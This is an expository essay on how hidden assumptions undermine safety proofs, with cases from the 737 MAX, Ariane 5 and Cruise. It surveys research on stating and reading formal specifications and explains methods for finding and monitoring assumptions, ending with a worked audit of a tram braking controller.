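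Boeing's emergency procedure for a runaway stabilizer could serve as a task model. The pilot has to:

1. hold the control column firmly
2. disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle if they are on
3. set two switches to cut off the electric trim
4. trim the aircraft by hand.

If the modelled pilot always completes the four-step procedure, a checker can prove that MCAS stops moving the stabilizer. Researchers can also let the modelled pilot skip any of the steps, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the procedure. In the eight versions without step 3, which turns off the electric trim, MCAS can act again. But these versions don't include a pilot who completes step 3 and later reverses it, as the Ethiopian crew apparently did. The modeller has to think of that possibility and add it.

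Another approach looks for mode confusion, in which the operator believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Rushby's 2002 paper *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* describes both the machine and the operator's beliefs about it as state machines, then uses a model checker to search for events after which the two disagree. Its example is the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, on which a pilot could unintentionally cancel a planned level-off.

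A simplified autopilot illustrates the method. The pilot sets a target altitude of 3,000 metres and arms it. At 2,900 metres, the autopilot starts to level off and disarms the target, which is no longer needed. Until the aircraft is level, the pilot can turn a wheel to change the rate of climb, which always puts the autopilot into climb mode. After that, the wheel has no effect. The pilot believes that arming the target guarantees that the aircraft will level off at that altitude, and that the wheel only changes how quickly it gets there.

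| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms the target | Climbing, target armed | Will stop at 3,000 metres |
| Aircraft reaches 2,900 metres | Levelling off, target disarmed | Will stop at 3,000 metres |
| Pilot turns the wheel | Climbing, target disarmed | Will stop at 3,000 metres |

After the third event, the autopilot has no target and the aircraft will climb past 3,000 metres. Whenever the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, the autopilot should be climbing with the target armed, levelling off, or already level. A model checker checking this property would report the three events as a counterexample.

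The designers could fix this by making the wheel re-arm the target if the pilot turns it during the level-off. The combined model then has only four reachable states: climbing before the pilot arms the target, climbing with it armed, levelling off, and level. The property holds in all four. The airline could instead teach pilots that the wheel cancels the level-off. Changing the pilot's beliefs in the model also makes the check succeed, but the proof then depends on pilots remembering this rule when they are busy just below the target altitude.

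Modelers have to get the operators' beliefs from sources such as training material or specialists in human factors. According to House Transportation Committee Democrats, 737 MAX pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed. A state machine based on what the pilots had learned would therefore have contained no reason for the stabilizer to keep moving, and a checker could have reported the difference between that state machine and the aircraft's behavior. The checker would not have shown how long pilots needed to work out what was happening.

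The pilot in the autopilot example notices every event and never gets tired. Real pilots may need several seconds to make sense of a surprise and may respond more slowly at the end of a long night. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed people's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. Bolton and colleagues also cover models that include rules for how people choose their next action. These rules can produce some realistic mistakes, but anyone who applies them to a frightened crew is assuming that they still hold.

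A modeller can represent slow reactions by allowing a delay. If the delay has no limit, hardly any system that needs a pilot's help will be safe, but a fixed limit, as in the ACAS X proofs, leaves out slower pilots. The modeller can keep the limit as a variable, as with the vehicle's speed at the junction, prove how large it can safely be, and measure how long pilots take. Those measurements must be made under the stress and alerts of a real failure, which Boeing's simulator tests did not include. According to the NTSB, a 2002 study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but regulators still didn't require them.

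### One assumption in every copy

Engineers protect critical equipment against breakdowns by installing more than one copy. Suppose each copy breaks down independently with probability p during a flight, and with probability q a condition arises that disables all of them. With n copies, the probability of losing every one is

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 10,000, a single unit fails on about 11 flights in 10,000. A second unit reduces this to about 1.01, and a third to about 1.00. More copies cannot bring the failure rate below q. On Ariane 5's first flight, the planned trajectory was certain to make BH too large, so q was in effect 1, and all the units would have shut down however many backups there were.

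The rule that a unit must shut down after an error made this worse. The Inquiry Board attributes the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to the other unit makes sense when a part breaks, but here both units shut down with nothing physically wrong with them. A proof about the software has the same limitation as a backup unit running the same software, because it relies on the same assumptions for every unit.

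Backups of different kinds can also share an assumption. Spoilers and reverse thrust are separate mechanisms, but in Warsaw neither activated until the left landing gear touched down. On the 737 MAX, pilots were the backup for MCAS, but the false reading that activated it also set off alerts that made the pilots' task harder. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Indonesian investigators also criticised MCAS for relying on one sensor. The aircraft had a second sensor, which read about 20 degrees lower throughout the flight. Cruise's remote staff could help a taxi in trouble, but the taxi moved again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, before anyone could assess the situation.

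A check that compared the rotation of the wheels stopped the taxi. It used different evidence from the software that had misread the collision and didn't depend on the pedestrian's location, so it could still detect that something was wrong. The check wasn't meant to detect trapped pedestrians, and it took several seconds to work.

Safety systems are also more exposed to false assumptions than other equipment because people need them mainly in unusual conditions. If the A320's test for being on the ground had failed in ordinary landings, airlines would have noticed quickly. It failed in a fast, banked landing on a wet runway. Those conditions made the test's assumption false just when the crew most needed to brake early, so the failure was dangerous.

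### How often the assumptions held

Accident reports cannot show how often an assumption holds, because investigators start with a case in which it failed. The Airbus that crashed in Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights. The official report doesn't record on how many of them the software was slow to detect a landing, and a delay on a long, dry runway might have had no consequences. The NTSB's report covers three flights on which a false reading activated MCAS, and one of the three crews landed safely. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often pilots would cope.

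Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that its collision software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven a little over five million miles before the accident. At a constant rate within that range, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between about 5 and 39 percent, so the accident is compatible with the estimate but doesn't narrow it much.

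Investigators also have to choose which of many causes to emphasise. Someone counting accidents caused by false assumptions might include Warsaw because of the landing-gear conditions, or exclude it because the official report attributes the accident first to the crew. Data from flights that ended safely would provide a better measure. Flight recorders store the time when each leg registers a landing, so an airline could count the landings where the second leg registered several seconds after the first, including those where nobody noticed the delay.

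## Surveys of how assumptions are stated and read

Flight recorder data can show how often an assumption held, but an airline will check only if someone has stated the assumption. Researchers have studied which assumptions people state when they publish guarantees, and how well readers understand formal statements.

### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues, who wrote the step from model to world as an implication, also counted the assumptions behind published guarantees. They chose 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 about systems that combine software with physical machinery. Of these, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (checks and safeguards while a system runs).

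They first searched the papers for guarantees and the conditions attached to them. They looked for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as the word "assume", copied out each passage, and tried to write the condition as a formula. This produced 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They then gave every assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as sensing or timing, and revised the tags until new papers fitted them. Finally, they sorted the tags into four categories:

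| Category | What it covers | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The mathematical representation, its fit to the machine, neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Physical dynamics, limits on control, starting conditions, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

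The tag for properties of the chosen mathematical representation accounts for 35.5 percent of the 637 tags given to the 423 assumptions. Human behaviour is among the nine rarest tags, each of which accounts for less than 6 percent.

This is weak evidence that researchers neglect people, because Li and colleagues left out research on human interaction, where one would most expect assumptions about operators. They also left out security research, which affects the count of assumptions about attackers. They warn that some assumptions tagged as mathematical representation may belong under sensing or neural networks.

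The survey couldn't count hidden assumptions directly, because every entry in its database includes a quotation. An assumption that isn't reflected anywhere in the text, such as Bentley's assumption that low + high wouldn't overflow, wouldn't appear. But the counts do show which subjects authors write little about.

### Four gaps

Li and colleagues found that many guarantees of safety and robustness hold only if the system starts in a certain range of states. The shielded cart, for example, needs 10 metres to brake from 5 metres per second, so if someone switches the shield on when the cart is moving at that speed 8 metres from the line, the shield can't stop it in time. Two methods that both count as "robust" may work from entirely different starting states, and a user may assume that either works from any state.

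Authors also state little about sensing and perception. Assumptions about perception make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees, even though failing to see an obstacle can obviously cause an accident. One surveyed paper, however, assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which is exact enough for an engineer to check against a log.

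Papers also rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. Most treat a network as just another mathematical function, so if a guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure.

Finally, authors often describe uncertainty by a fixed limit when a probability would be more informative. Suppose a proof assumes that a sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres. If its errors actually follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, about one reading in 22 violates the assumption. Li and colleagues recommend stating such guarantees with two probabilities:

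Pr_D[Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the random process of collecting data, and Ω is the random course of a run. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of data collections would produce a system that keeps its guarantee on at least 99 percent of runs. This makes the risk explicit but still assumes that real runs follow the distribution Ω.

These are gaps in papers, and engineers may know more than they publish. Li and colleagues note that page limits or habits of academic writing could explain some omissions.

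### Reading and writing formulas

Stating an assumption precisely helps only if readers understand it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic. Two of the researchers had attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience seemed to notice.

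In one study, students on a logic course and researchers who already knew some temporal logic translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, gave similar tests to other groups, including specialists at a symposium on temporal logic.

| Group | People | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
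|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Symposium specialists, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners with a textbook but no lecture, 2022 | 31 | 48% | 66% |

The percentages are shares of answers. The groups didn't all get the same questions, and the specialists were short of time, so the table isn't a precise ranking of the groups. But every group made more mistakes in writing than in reading.

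A common misreading of the formula x U y ("x until y") can hide an assumption. The formula requires x to hold until y does, and it also requires y to hold eventually. About half of the 57 students missed the second requirement, as did two of the researchers. If engineers describe a second robot in a narrow passage by the formula blocked U clear, they assume that the passage will clear. A reader who takes the formula to mean "blocked until clear, if it ever clears" won't notice that the proof depends on this assumption. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, illustrate another misreading of x U y, in which x has to become false when y becomes true.

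People who write formulas often leave out a condition. In the later study, 14 people, some of them at the symposium, made the same mistake with "Red is on exactly once". They wrote:

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

The formula means that red is on at some step and stays off from the next step onward. Suppose red is on at step 1, off at step 2, on at step 3 and off from then on. The formula is true because of step 3, even though red was on twice.

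Greenman and colleagues study these mistakes but make one themselves when they call the formula (G red) U ¬red unsatisfiable, meaning that nothing could make it true. By the usual definition of "until" (U), the formula is true whenever red is off at the first step, because G red then doesn't have to hold at any step.

The error rates probably overstate how often people misread an average formula, because Greenman and colleagues selected questions that had misled earlier students. But the formulas were very short, and errors add up over a long specification. If a researcher has a 15 percent chance of misreading each formula, independently of the others, the chance of reading ten formulas correctly is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent.

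### Judging whether a specification is safe

A reviewer has to decide whether a specification permits anything unacceptable, as well as translate it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. (STL stands for signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities.) Participants saw the starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, along with a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

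Participants got 45 percent right on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing among the three answers. They were usually right about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right when a specification permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Participants who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Writing the specification in English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference.

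Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tested whether working through examples helps people judge specifications. Some of their 55 participants had to draw three permitted routes that won before calling a specification valid, or one permitted route that lost before calling it invalid. Excluding people who gave up, the average score was 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Participants who drew routes spent about twice as long on the task, but their scores of 66 percent without feedback and 67 percent with it were not significantly better than the control group's 62 percent.

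Among participants without feedback, those who wrongly accepted an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it than those who rightly rejected it. Even if three permitted routes win, a fourth may lose. One participant described the more suitable method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

The tasks were artificial, and most participants were members of the public with little training, whereas a professional reviewer would know the system and could use tools. But the studies contradict a common belief that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed this, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. They also summarise older experiments in which computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language, fell back on informal reasoning when a specification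 referred to real things.

### The word "proved"

People who rely on a verified system may never see its specification and may know only that someone has proved it secure. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", though some of these pages may deny the claim. The second result for "seL4 proofs" was an FAQ page explaining that the proofs do not guarantee that seL4 is unhackable or bug free.

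Specialists usually state that a proof depends on its modeling assumptions, but often in only a few words. Murray and van Oorschot quote a 2017 workshop report's claim that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". The words in brackets exclude Rowhammer and Spectre from this claim, but anyone repeating it can easily leave those words out. Murray and van Oorschot compare such conditions to the fine print of an insurance policy.

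A short summary may also hide which system the proof is about. WireGuard is a protocol for private network connections. In 2018, Dowling and Paterson published a security proof for a version with one extra message. They added the message so that they could analyse the protocol's two phases separately, and nobody had implemented that version at the time. Someone who heard only that WireGuard had been "proved secure" would have been wrong to think the proof covered the program on their computer.

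Sellers and buyers may both have reasons to leave out the conditions on a guarantee. The dispute over libcrux was partly about whether verification serves as marketing. Murray and van Oorschot suggest that some buyers choose verified products to limit their legal liability, whether or not they believe in the guarantees. They also conjecture, without data, that the people most likely to speak of unqualified guarantees are the least likely to ask whether the assumptions hold.

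### What specialists and practitioners report

Even specialists don't agree on what "formal methods" means. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 prominent specialists to answer 30 questions, and 130 did. Asked whether it is possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods, about 38 percent chose "definitely" or "probably", and 62 percent "probably not" or "definitely not". Some respondents complained that the question didn't define "trustworthy".

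Garavel and colleagues defined formal methods on the questionnaire's first page, but the comments still revealed at least four interpretations. The widest included any use of mathematics in computer science, and the narrowest included only fully mathematical methods based on proof. Some specialists also counted type checking, which most programmers use every day. So a customer who learns that a company used formal methods can't tell from this whether anyone proved anything about the product.

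In *Formal Methods*, Gleirscher (2018) surveyed people in industry and universities about formal methods in mission-critical software. Respondents increasingly intended to use these methods but found them hard to use, and skills and education were among the main obstacles. If few people have the skills to write a proof, few can probably check its assumptions, though this is an inference. The results concern opinions and intentions, so they don't show how often practitioners write assumptions down or check them.

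### Why gaps are easy to miss

Part of the explanation is that many assumptions are in a model's definitions without being stated in the text. The evidence for this is from individual cases, such as the ARM model's fixed value for UNKNOWN results. A large share of Li and colleagues' tags were modelling tags, which is consistent with this explanation, but they counted assumptions they could quote, so they didn't measure how many exist only in definitions.

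Few readers can check those definitions. The comprehension studies measured error rates for short formulas, so we can only infer that people would also miss a good deal in a long model. Benjamin Pierce's week with seL4's main theorem supports this inference, though it is one person's estimate, given in an email. The tendency to accept invalid specifications may matter more than the misreadings, because to notice a missing assumption, a reader has to imagine a case that the author left out. People in the capture-the-flag study did worst at a similar task, finding a permitted plan that lost.

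The idea that people repeat the word "proved" without the proof's conditions has the weakest evidence, consisting of a web count from 2018 and a few examples. Someone could measure this by sampling verified products, listing the assumptions in each proof, and recording which ones also appear in the paper's abstract, the product's documentation and its advertisement.

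## Methods for finding, testing and monitoring assumptions

Most people find it hard to imagine a case that an author left out, so engineers have developed methods that help find such cases. The methods that take the least effort need only the formal model and a solver. Others compare the model with the real system or keep checking an assumption while the system runs.

### Checks on the premises

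An engineer can check whether premises contradict each other by leaving out the property to be proved and asking a solver for values that satisfy all the premises at once. In the delivery robot example, the premises include both a sensor accuracy of 0.1 metres and a sensor error of 0.3 metres, so the solver reports that no such values exist.

The engineer can test for vacuity by replacing the property's conclusion with "false". The shared printer's property was G(r → F g), meaning that a grant follows every request. Replacing F g gives G(r → false), which is true only if nobody ever sends a request. If the tool proves this version too, the original proof was vacuous. If the tool refutes it, the counterexample is a run that contains a request, and the engineer can check whether it looks like normal use.

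Both checks take little effort, and they are worth running because the IBM group found that about a fifth of specifications passed vacuously at first. But they can't detect a false premise that is consistent with the others. For example, the premise "Every vehicle moves at 5 metres per second or faster" contradicts none of the others, and it is easy to imagine traffic that satisfies it.

### Breaking the program on purpose

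If an engineer removes a feature that users need and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require that feature. Fonseca and colleagues automated this test for IronFleet. Their tool changes conditions, blocks updates or comments out statements at random, then runs the verifier again. In three functions, it took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the handling of repeated requests and still passed verification.

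The tool's users have to choose which functions to alter. Fonseca and colleagues already knew what was missing, but someone who didn't would have to search much more code and then decide which surviving changes matter. A change to a log message, for example, should survive.

They also examined the specification without altering any code, by combining it with the specification of a simple counter and proving that a single operation could leave the counter in any state. Anyone who expects an operation to take effect once will see that the specification is missing something.

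### Which premises a proof uses

Engineers can remove premises instead of code. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, treat a model as a list of equations and look for a small subset, called a core, that is enough to prove the property. The simplest method deletes one equation at a time, retries the proof, and restores the equation only if the proof fails.

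In one example, a program calculates a number with some function f, takes its absolute value and adds it to a running total that starts at zero. The total is never negative, whatever f does, so the core doesn't include f. An engineer who thought the proof established something about f would learn that it doesn't. A core can also include something unexpected, such as an equation that somebody added as a temporary simplification.

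The simple method, which repeats the proof for every equation, is slow. With a limit of one hour per model, it ran out of time on 19 of 476 models. A faster algorithm reuses information from the original proof, and it increased proof time by an average of 17 to 80 percent, depending on the solver. Its cores were on average about 21 percent larger than cores guaranteed to contain nothing unnecessary, though one was more than eight times as large.

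A core can leave out things that matter. Suppose a train is modelled with two brakes that always work, either of which can stop it. A proof that the train stops needs only one brake, so the tool may list either one in the core. Ghassabani and colleagues found that different solvers and algorithms produced nearly the same core on average, but for some models the cores had little in common.

The method also can't list a premise that isn't an equation. The model checker that Ghassabani and colleagues used calculates with mathematical integers, so no core would include Bentley's assumption about the size of low + high.

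### The weakest environment

In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer start with no assumptions about a component's surroundings and calculate which ones it needs. For example, the component might be a level-crossing barrier that is either up or down, and is initially up. A signaller lowers and raises it, and trains arrive. The property is that no train arrives while the barrier is up.

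The first step is to combine the component with the property, so that any violation leads to an error state:

| Barrier | Signaller lowers it | Signaller raises it | Train arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Impossible | Error |
| Down | Impossible | Up | Stays down |

The second step looks for states from which the component could reach the error without any outside event, and counts them as errors too. The barrier has no such states. The third step removes the error state and keeps every sequence of outside events that can't lead to it. The resulting assumption is that a train arrives only after the signaller has lowered the barrier and before the signaller raises it again.

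Any weaker assumption would allow a train to arrive while the barrier is up. The assumption also contains no unnecessary restrictions, such as a limit on how early the signaller lowers the barrier or on how many trains pass before the signaller raises it.

Now suppose a worn latch sometimes lets the barrier rise by itself, and nobody outside can tell. After the signaller lowers it, the barrier may be up or down, so any train might cause an error. The method excludes every sequence that might lead to an error, which leaves only the assumption that no train ever arrives, a useful warning about the latch.

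Giannakopoulou and colleagues applied the method to part of the software of an experimental Mars rover. They also suggested monitoring the calculated assumption at runtime, to give a warning when the environment violates it.

The calculated assumption covers only events in the model. The barrier model has no event for a train leaving the crossing, so the assumption allows the signaller to raise the barrier while the train is still there.

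### How far the surroundings can stray

Engineers often know how operators or networks are supposed to behave. In *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) subtract this normal behavior from all the sequences that the weakest assumption allows, which leaves the deviations that the system can tolerate. There may be infinitely many, so their tool groups them and shows the shortest example from each group.

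One of their models resembles the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients fatal overdoses. An operator selects X-rays by mistake, goes back, selects the much weaker electron beam, confirms and fires. In the original design, the machine may still be switching modes and can fire the X-ray beam without the device that spreads it. A redesigned version fires only after the switch is complete. The tool took about a second to list three kinds of operator error, including this one, that only the redesign tolerates.

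The tool also gave results that Zhang and colleagues hadn't expected. They analysed a protocol for unreliable networks and got 107 groups of tolerated deviations. Lost, duplicated and corrupted messages explained 99 of them. The other eight involved acknowledgements that the receiver had never sent, which a malicious network might forge. A simpler protocol tolerated four kinds of corruption, though they had expected it to tolerate no deviations. This happened because its specification was weak, requiring inputs and outputs to alternate but not requiring the right bit to arrive.

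These models were small, with at most 30 states. The tool doesn't estimate how likely any deviation is. CMU SODA's *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs* describes later work on redesigning systems to tolerate more deviations.

### Testing the edges of the proved code

The methods above mostly take the model as given. To check it against a real system, Fonseca and colleagues wrote three small programs that connect directly to Verdi's unproved code, without the proved part. Each tests one assumption of the proof: that messages between servers arrive intact, that messages between clients and servers do, or that the log survives a crash. Their toolkit also includes the program they used to cause network and disk faults while searching for bugs. They tested the verifiers by setting up checks that should fail and seeing whether the failures were reported.

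The whole toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs in the study. The researchers built it after finding those bugs, so this doesn't show what share of unknown bugs it would find. The three it misses are the stack overflow in Verdi, the check that could never fail in Chapar's example program, and a verifier that reported no errors after a user had interrupted it.

### Replaying real runs

Engineers can also record what a system does and check whether the model allows it. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe et al., 2024) describes this method for a Microsoft system that keeps tamper-proof records on several servers. During tests, the servers log events such as receiving a message. A tool then searches for a run of the model that matches every line of the log in order. If no such run exists, the model, the code or the logging is wrong.

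This exposed an assumption that would be hard to notice by reading. The model represented the network as a set of messages, and a set holds only one copy of each item, so sending a message twice was the same as sending it once. To match real runs, Howard and colleagues had to count copies, and could then check what happens when the network duplicates messages.

They found six serious faults before any of them affected a customer:

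| Fault | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| The servers counted votes from an old and a new group together | 48 hours of model checking on 128 processor cores |
| A leader confirmed entries from an earlier leader too soon | Comparing the code with the model by hand |
| A refusal could make a leader confirm entries wrongly | Replay, then simulation of the corrected model |
| A server could delete confirmed entries | Replay of existing tests |
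| A server acknowledged entries beyond those it had just received | Replay, during work on the previous fault |
| A departing server stopped responding too early | Simulation, after changes that brought the model closer to the code |

Existing tests had triggered the fourth fault but still passed, because they checked only a few chosen conditions. Replay, in contrast, compares every logged event with the model. The first repair of the second fault also passed all the tests, but months later, simulation of a more accurate model showed it was unsafe.

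Adding the logging took about a day, but making most of the logs match the model took two months of an engineer's time. A second, simpler model took about a week. Replay covers only the situations that the tests create, whereas ALVIE chose its own inputs when learning a model of Sancus.

The recordings may also come from something other than the real environment. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examined a working restaurant's payment software, which has to keep the register, the card terminal and a payment company in agreement. The study combined a model checker, replay of 101 recorded steps and tests of the real code, and found seven gaps in how the software handles failures. In two test runs, the software accepted $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and marked the order as paid.

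All these runs used an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. Dubray then sent a repeated payment request to the company's own test service. The reply had the number of the earlier payment inside a link, but the restaurant's software looked for it in a separate field, so an entire recovery procedure could never run with the real service. The emulator put the number in that separate field because it came from the same people and AI models as the software and contained the same misunderstanding. More replays against the emulator would therefore not have exposed the problem.

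Dubray owns the restaurant and built the system with Claude models, which also carried out the audit. As the owner, Dubray knew that not every employee should be able to give refunds, a rule that was not in the code or the model. Dubray removed automatic refunds from an early version of the repair because they would have let every employee give refunds.

### Assumptions written out by AI

In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 89 published algorithms that make language models faster or smaller and had an AI rewrite them as proofs that Lean checks, with the assumptions stated separately. A further test confirms that every line of an algorithm's logic corresponds to a statement in the proof document, so the AI can't skip an awkward line.

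Each proof records which theorems use which assumptions. In one of the algorithms, a small model drafts the next few words and a large model checks them all at once. A later version drops the assumption that every draft has the same length. Only the claim about how much computation the algorithm needs depends on that assumption, so the theorem that the output follows the large model's probabilities still holds. Such records partly answer Murray and van Oorschot's question about how much of a proof still holds when an assumption fails.

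Sadalski and colleagues built the system to invent better algorithms by changing one assumption at a time, and many of their "assumptions" are design choices. They state its limits as an audit tool. A person has to confirm that the formal problem is the one the field cares about. Some things, such as the quality of a language model's answers, can't be proved and have to be measured with a benchmark. The AI also decides how to divide an algorithm into assumptions, and may leave some implicit. A second attempt could give a different list, and they haven't measured how much the lists vary.

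### Hazard analysis and recorded doubts

Some methods start from possible accidents instead of a model or a program. In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed, a team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The team then draws a diagram showing what controls each part of the system, including operators and managers. For each command in the diagram, the team asks how it could be dangerous and what could cause that.

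Take a driverless tram whose braking controller comes with a proof that it never hits a stationary obstacle on the track ahead. For the command to brake, the team might write:

| How the command could be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The radar overlooks a person lying on the track |
| It comes in the wrong situation | Hard braking throws standing passengers to the floor |
| It comes too early or too late | The computer is busy and misses a cycle |
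| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A remote operator releases the brakes on a slope |

None of these requires reading the proof. The passenger example concerns the requirement, since the tram could injure passengers without hitting anything. STPA is therefore well suited to finding assumptions about people and procedures, which model-based methods miss unless someone has modelled them. Its results depend on what the team knows, so another team might produce a different table.

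An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. In Assurance 2.0, an approach that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed, the writers also record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be wrong. They then have to answer each one or explain why they accept the remaining risk. If the claim is that a tram's brakes meet their specification, a defeater might be that all the tests took place in summer. Recording a defeater makes it harder to forget, but somebody has to think of it first, and a team that needs approval soon has little reason to look for more.

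We have little evidence about which of these methods finds the most assumptions. Howard and colleagues used several on one protocol, and so did Dubray. Dubray credits four of the seven gaps to the model checker, one to writing the model and two to running the code. But in both projects the same people applied the methods one after another, and each result influenced what they looked at next. In a fair comparison, separate teams would work on the same system, with known false assumptions in it.

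### Monitors

A runtime monitor checks an assumption while the system is in use. Engineers can write one by hand, but it may check something slightly different from what the proof requires. ModelPlex, by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the monitor from the formal model and proves that it checks the right condition.

The tram's proof assumes that the brakes reduce its speed by at least 1.25 metres per second every second. If the speed was v at one measurement and the tram has been braking for t seconds since, the model allows a new speed v⁺ only if

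v⁺ ≤ v − 1.25t

ModelPlex produces such conditions for everything in the model that the system can measure. As long as the measurements are correct and satisfy the conditions, the model allows the real run, so the theorem applies to it. ModelPlex can also check a controller's decision before the system carries it out, which is useful when the controller is unproved.

Many assumptions can't be confirmed or ruled out with certainty. Ruchkin and colleagues (2022) therefore use monitors that each estimate the probability that an assumption holds, and combine the probabilities according to how the proof uses the assumptions. Suppose the tram's proof assumes good brakes and a working radar, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9. Both hold with probability 0.855 if the two are independent, but if they may be dependent, the probability could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.9.

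The range widens as monitors are added. If ten assumptions each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all hold is about 0.6 assuming independence, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95. The individual probabilities also have to be well calibrated, meaning an assumption holds 95 percent of the time when its monitor outputs 0.95. In two case studies, the combined probability predicted safety violations better than the separate monitors did.

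### How late a warning can be

When a monitor detects a violated assumption, the proof no longer applies. In *A Science of CPS Robustness*, Tabuada wants specifications under which a small violation of an assumption causes only a small violation of the guarantee. Without such specifications, a system needs a fallback that is safe under the assumptions that still hold. Ariane 5's guidance unit shut down and the Cruise taxi pulled over, and both were the wrong fallback.

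Suppose the tram is travelling at 10 metres per second. At the assumed braking rate of 1.25 metres per second squared, it needs 10² / (2 × 1.25) = 40 metres to stop, so it starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle. If wet leaves on the rails reduce the braking rate to 0.5 metres per second squared, the tram needs 100 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 7.7 metres per second.

As a fallback, the tram has a track brake, which presses magnets against the rail and doesn't depend on the grip of the wheels. With it, the tram slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. If it comes on t seconds after ordinary braking starts, the tram stops in time provided that

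(10t − 0.25t²) + (10 − 0.5t)² / 5 ≤ 40

The first part is the distance covered before the track brake comes on, and the second is the distance needed after that. The condition holds for t up to about 2.7 seconds. The table assumes the tram responds to a warning at once, with whatever brakes it has.

| When the warning comes | Wheel brakes only | With the track brake |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds before braking would normally start | Stops in time | Stops in time |
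| 3 seconds before | Hits at 5.5 m/s | Stops in time |
| As braking starts | Hits at 7.7 m/s | Stops in time |
| 2.6 seconds after | Hits at 7.7 m/s | Stops in time |
| 3 seconds after | Hits at 7.7 m/s | Hits at 3.3 m/s |
| 4 seconds after | Hits at 7.7 m/s | Hits at 6.6 m/s |

A monitor that measures braking can't give a warning until the tram brakes, so it is useless here for a tram that has wheel brakes but no track brake. Such a tram needs an earlier sign, like a report from the tram in front.

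The track brake doesn't act instantly either. If it takes a second to grip, the monitor has about 1.7 seconds to detect the problem. In that time, the tram's speed drifts about 1.26 metres per second from the model's prediction, so the alarm has to go off before the difference gets that large. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second, two readings can differ by 0.4 with nothing wrong. The engineers can set the alarm anywhere between 0.4 and 1.26 metres per second. A lower setting gives more false alarms, and each one throws passengers forward.

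The monitor also relies on assumptions. If it calculates speed from the rotation of the wheels, and the wheels lock and slide on the leaves, it will show the tram as stopped while it is still moving. It needs a speed measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels, such as radar aimed at the ground.

### An audit of the tram's controller

The controller runs every T = 0.1 seconds. It measures the speed v and the distance d to the nearest obstacle, and lets the tram drive on only if

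d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2b)

A is the tram's maximum acceleration, 1 metre per second squared, and b is its assumed braking rate, 1.25 metres per second squared. The first two terms give the furthest the tram can travel before the controller runs again, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. If the condition fails, the controller brakes. At 10 metres per second, this happens when the obstacle is closer than 41.8 metres. Induction over the controller's cycles shows that a tram that starts far enough away never hits a stationary obstacle.

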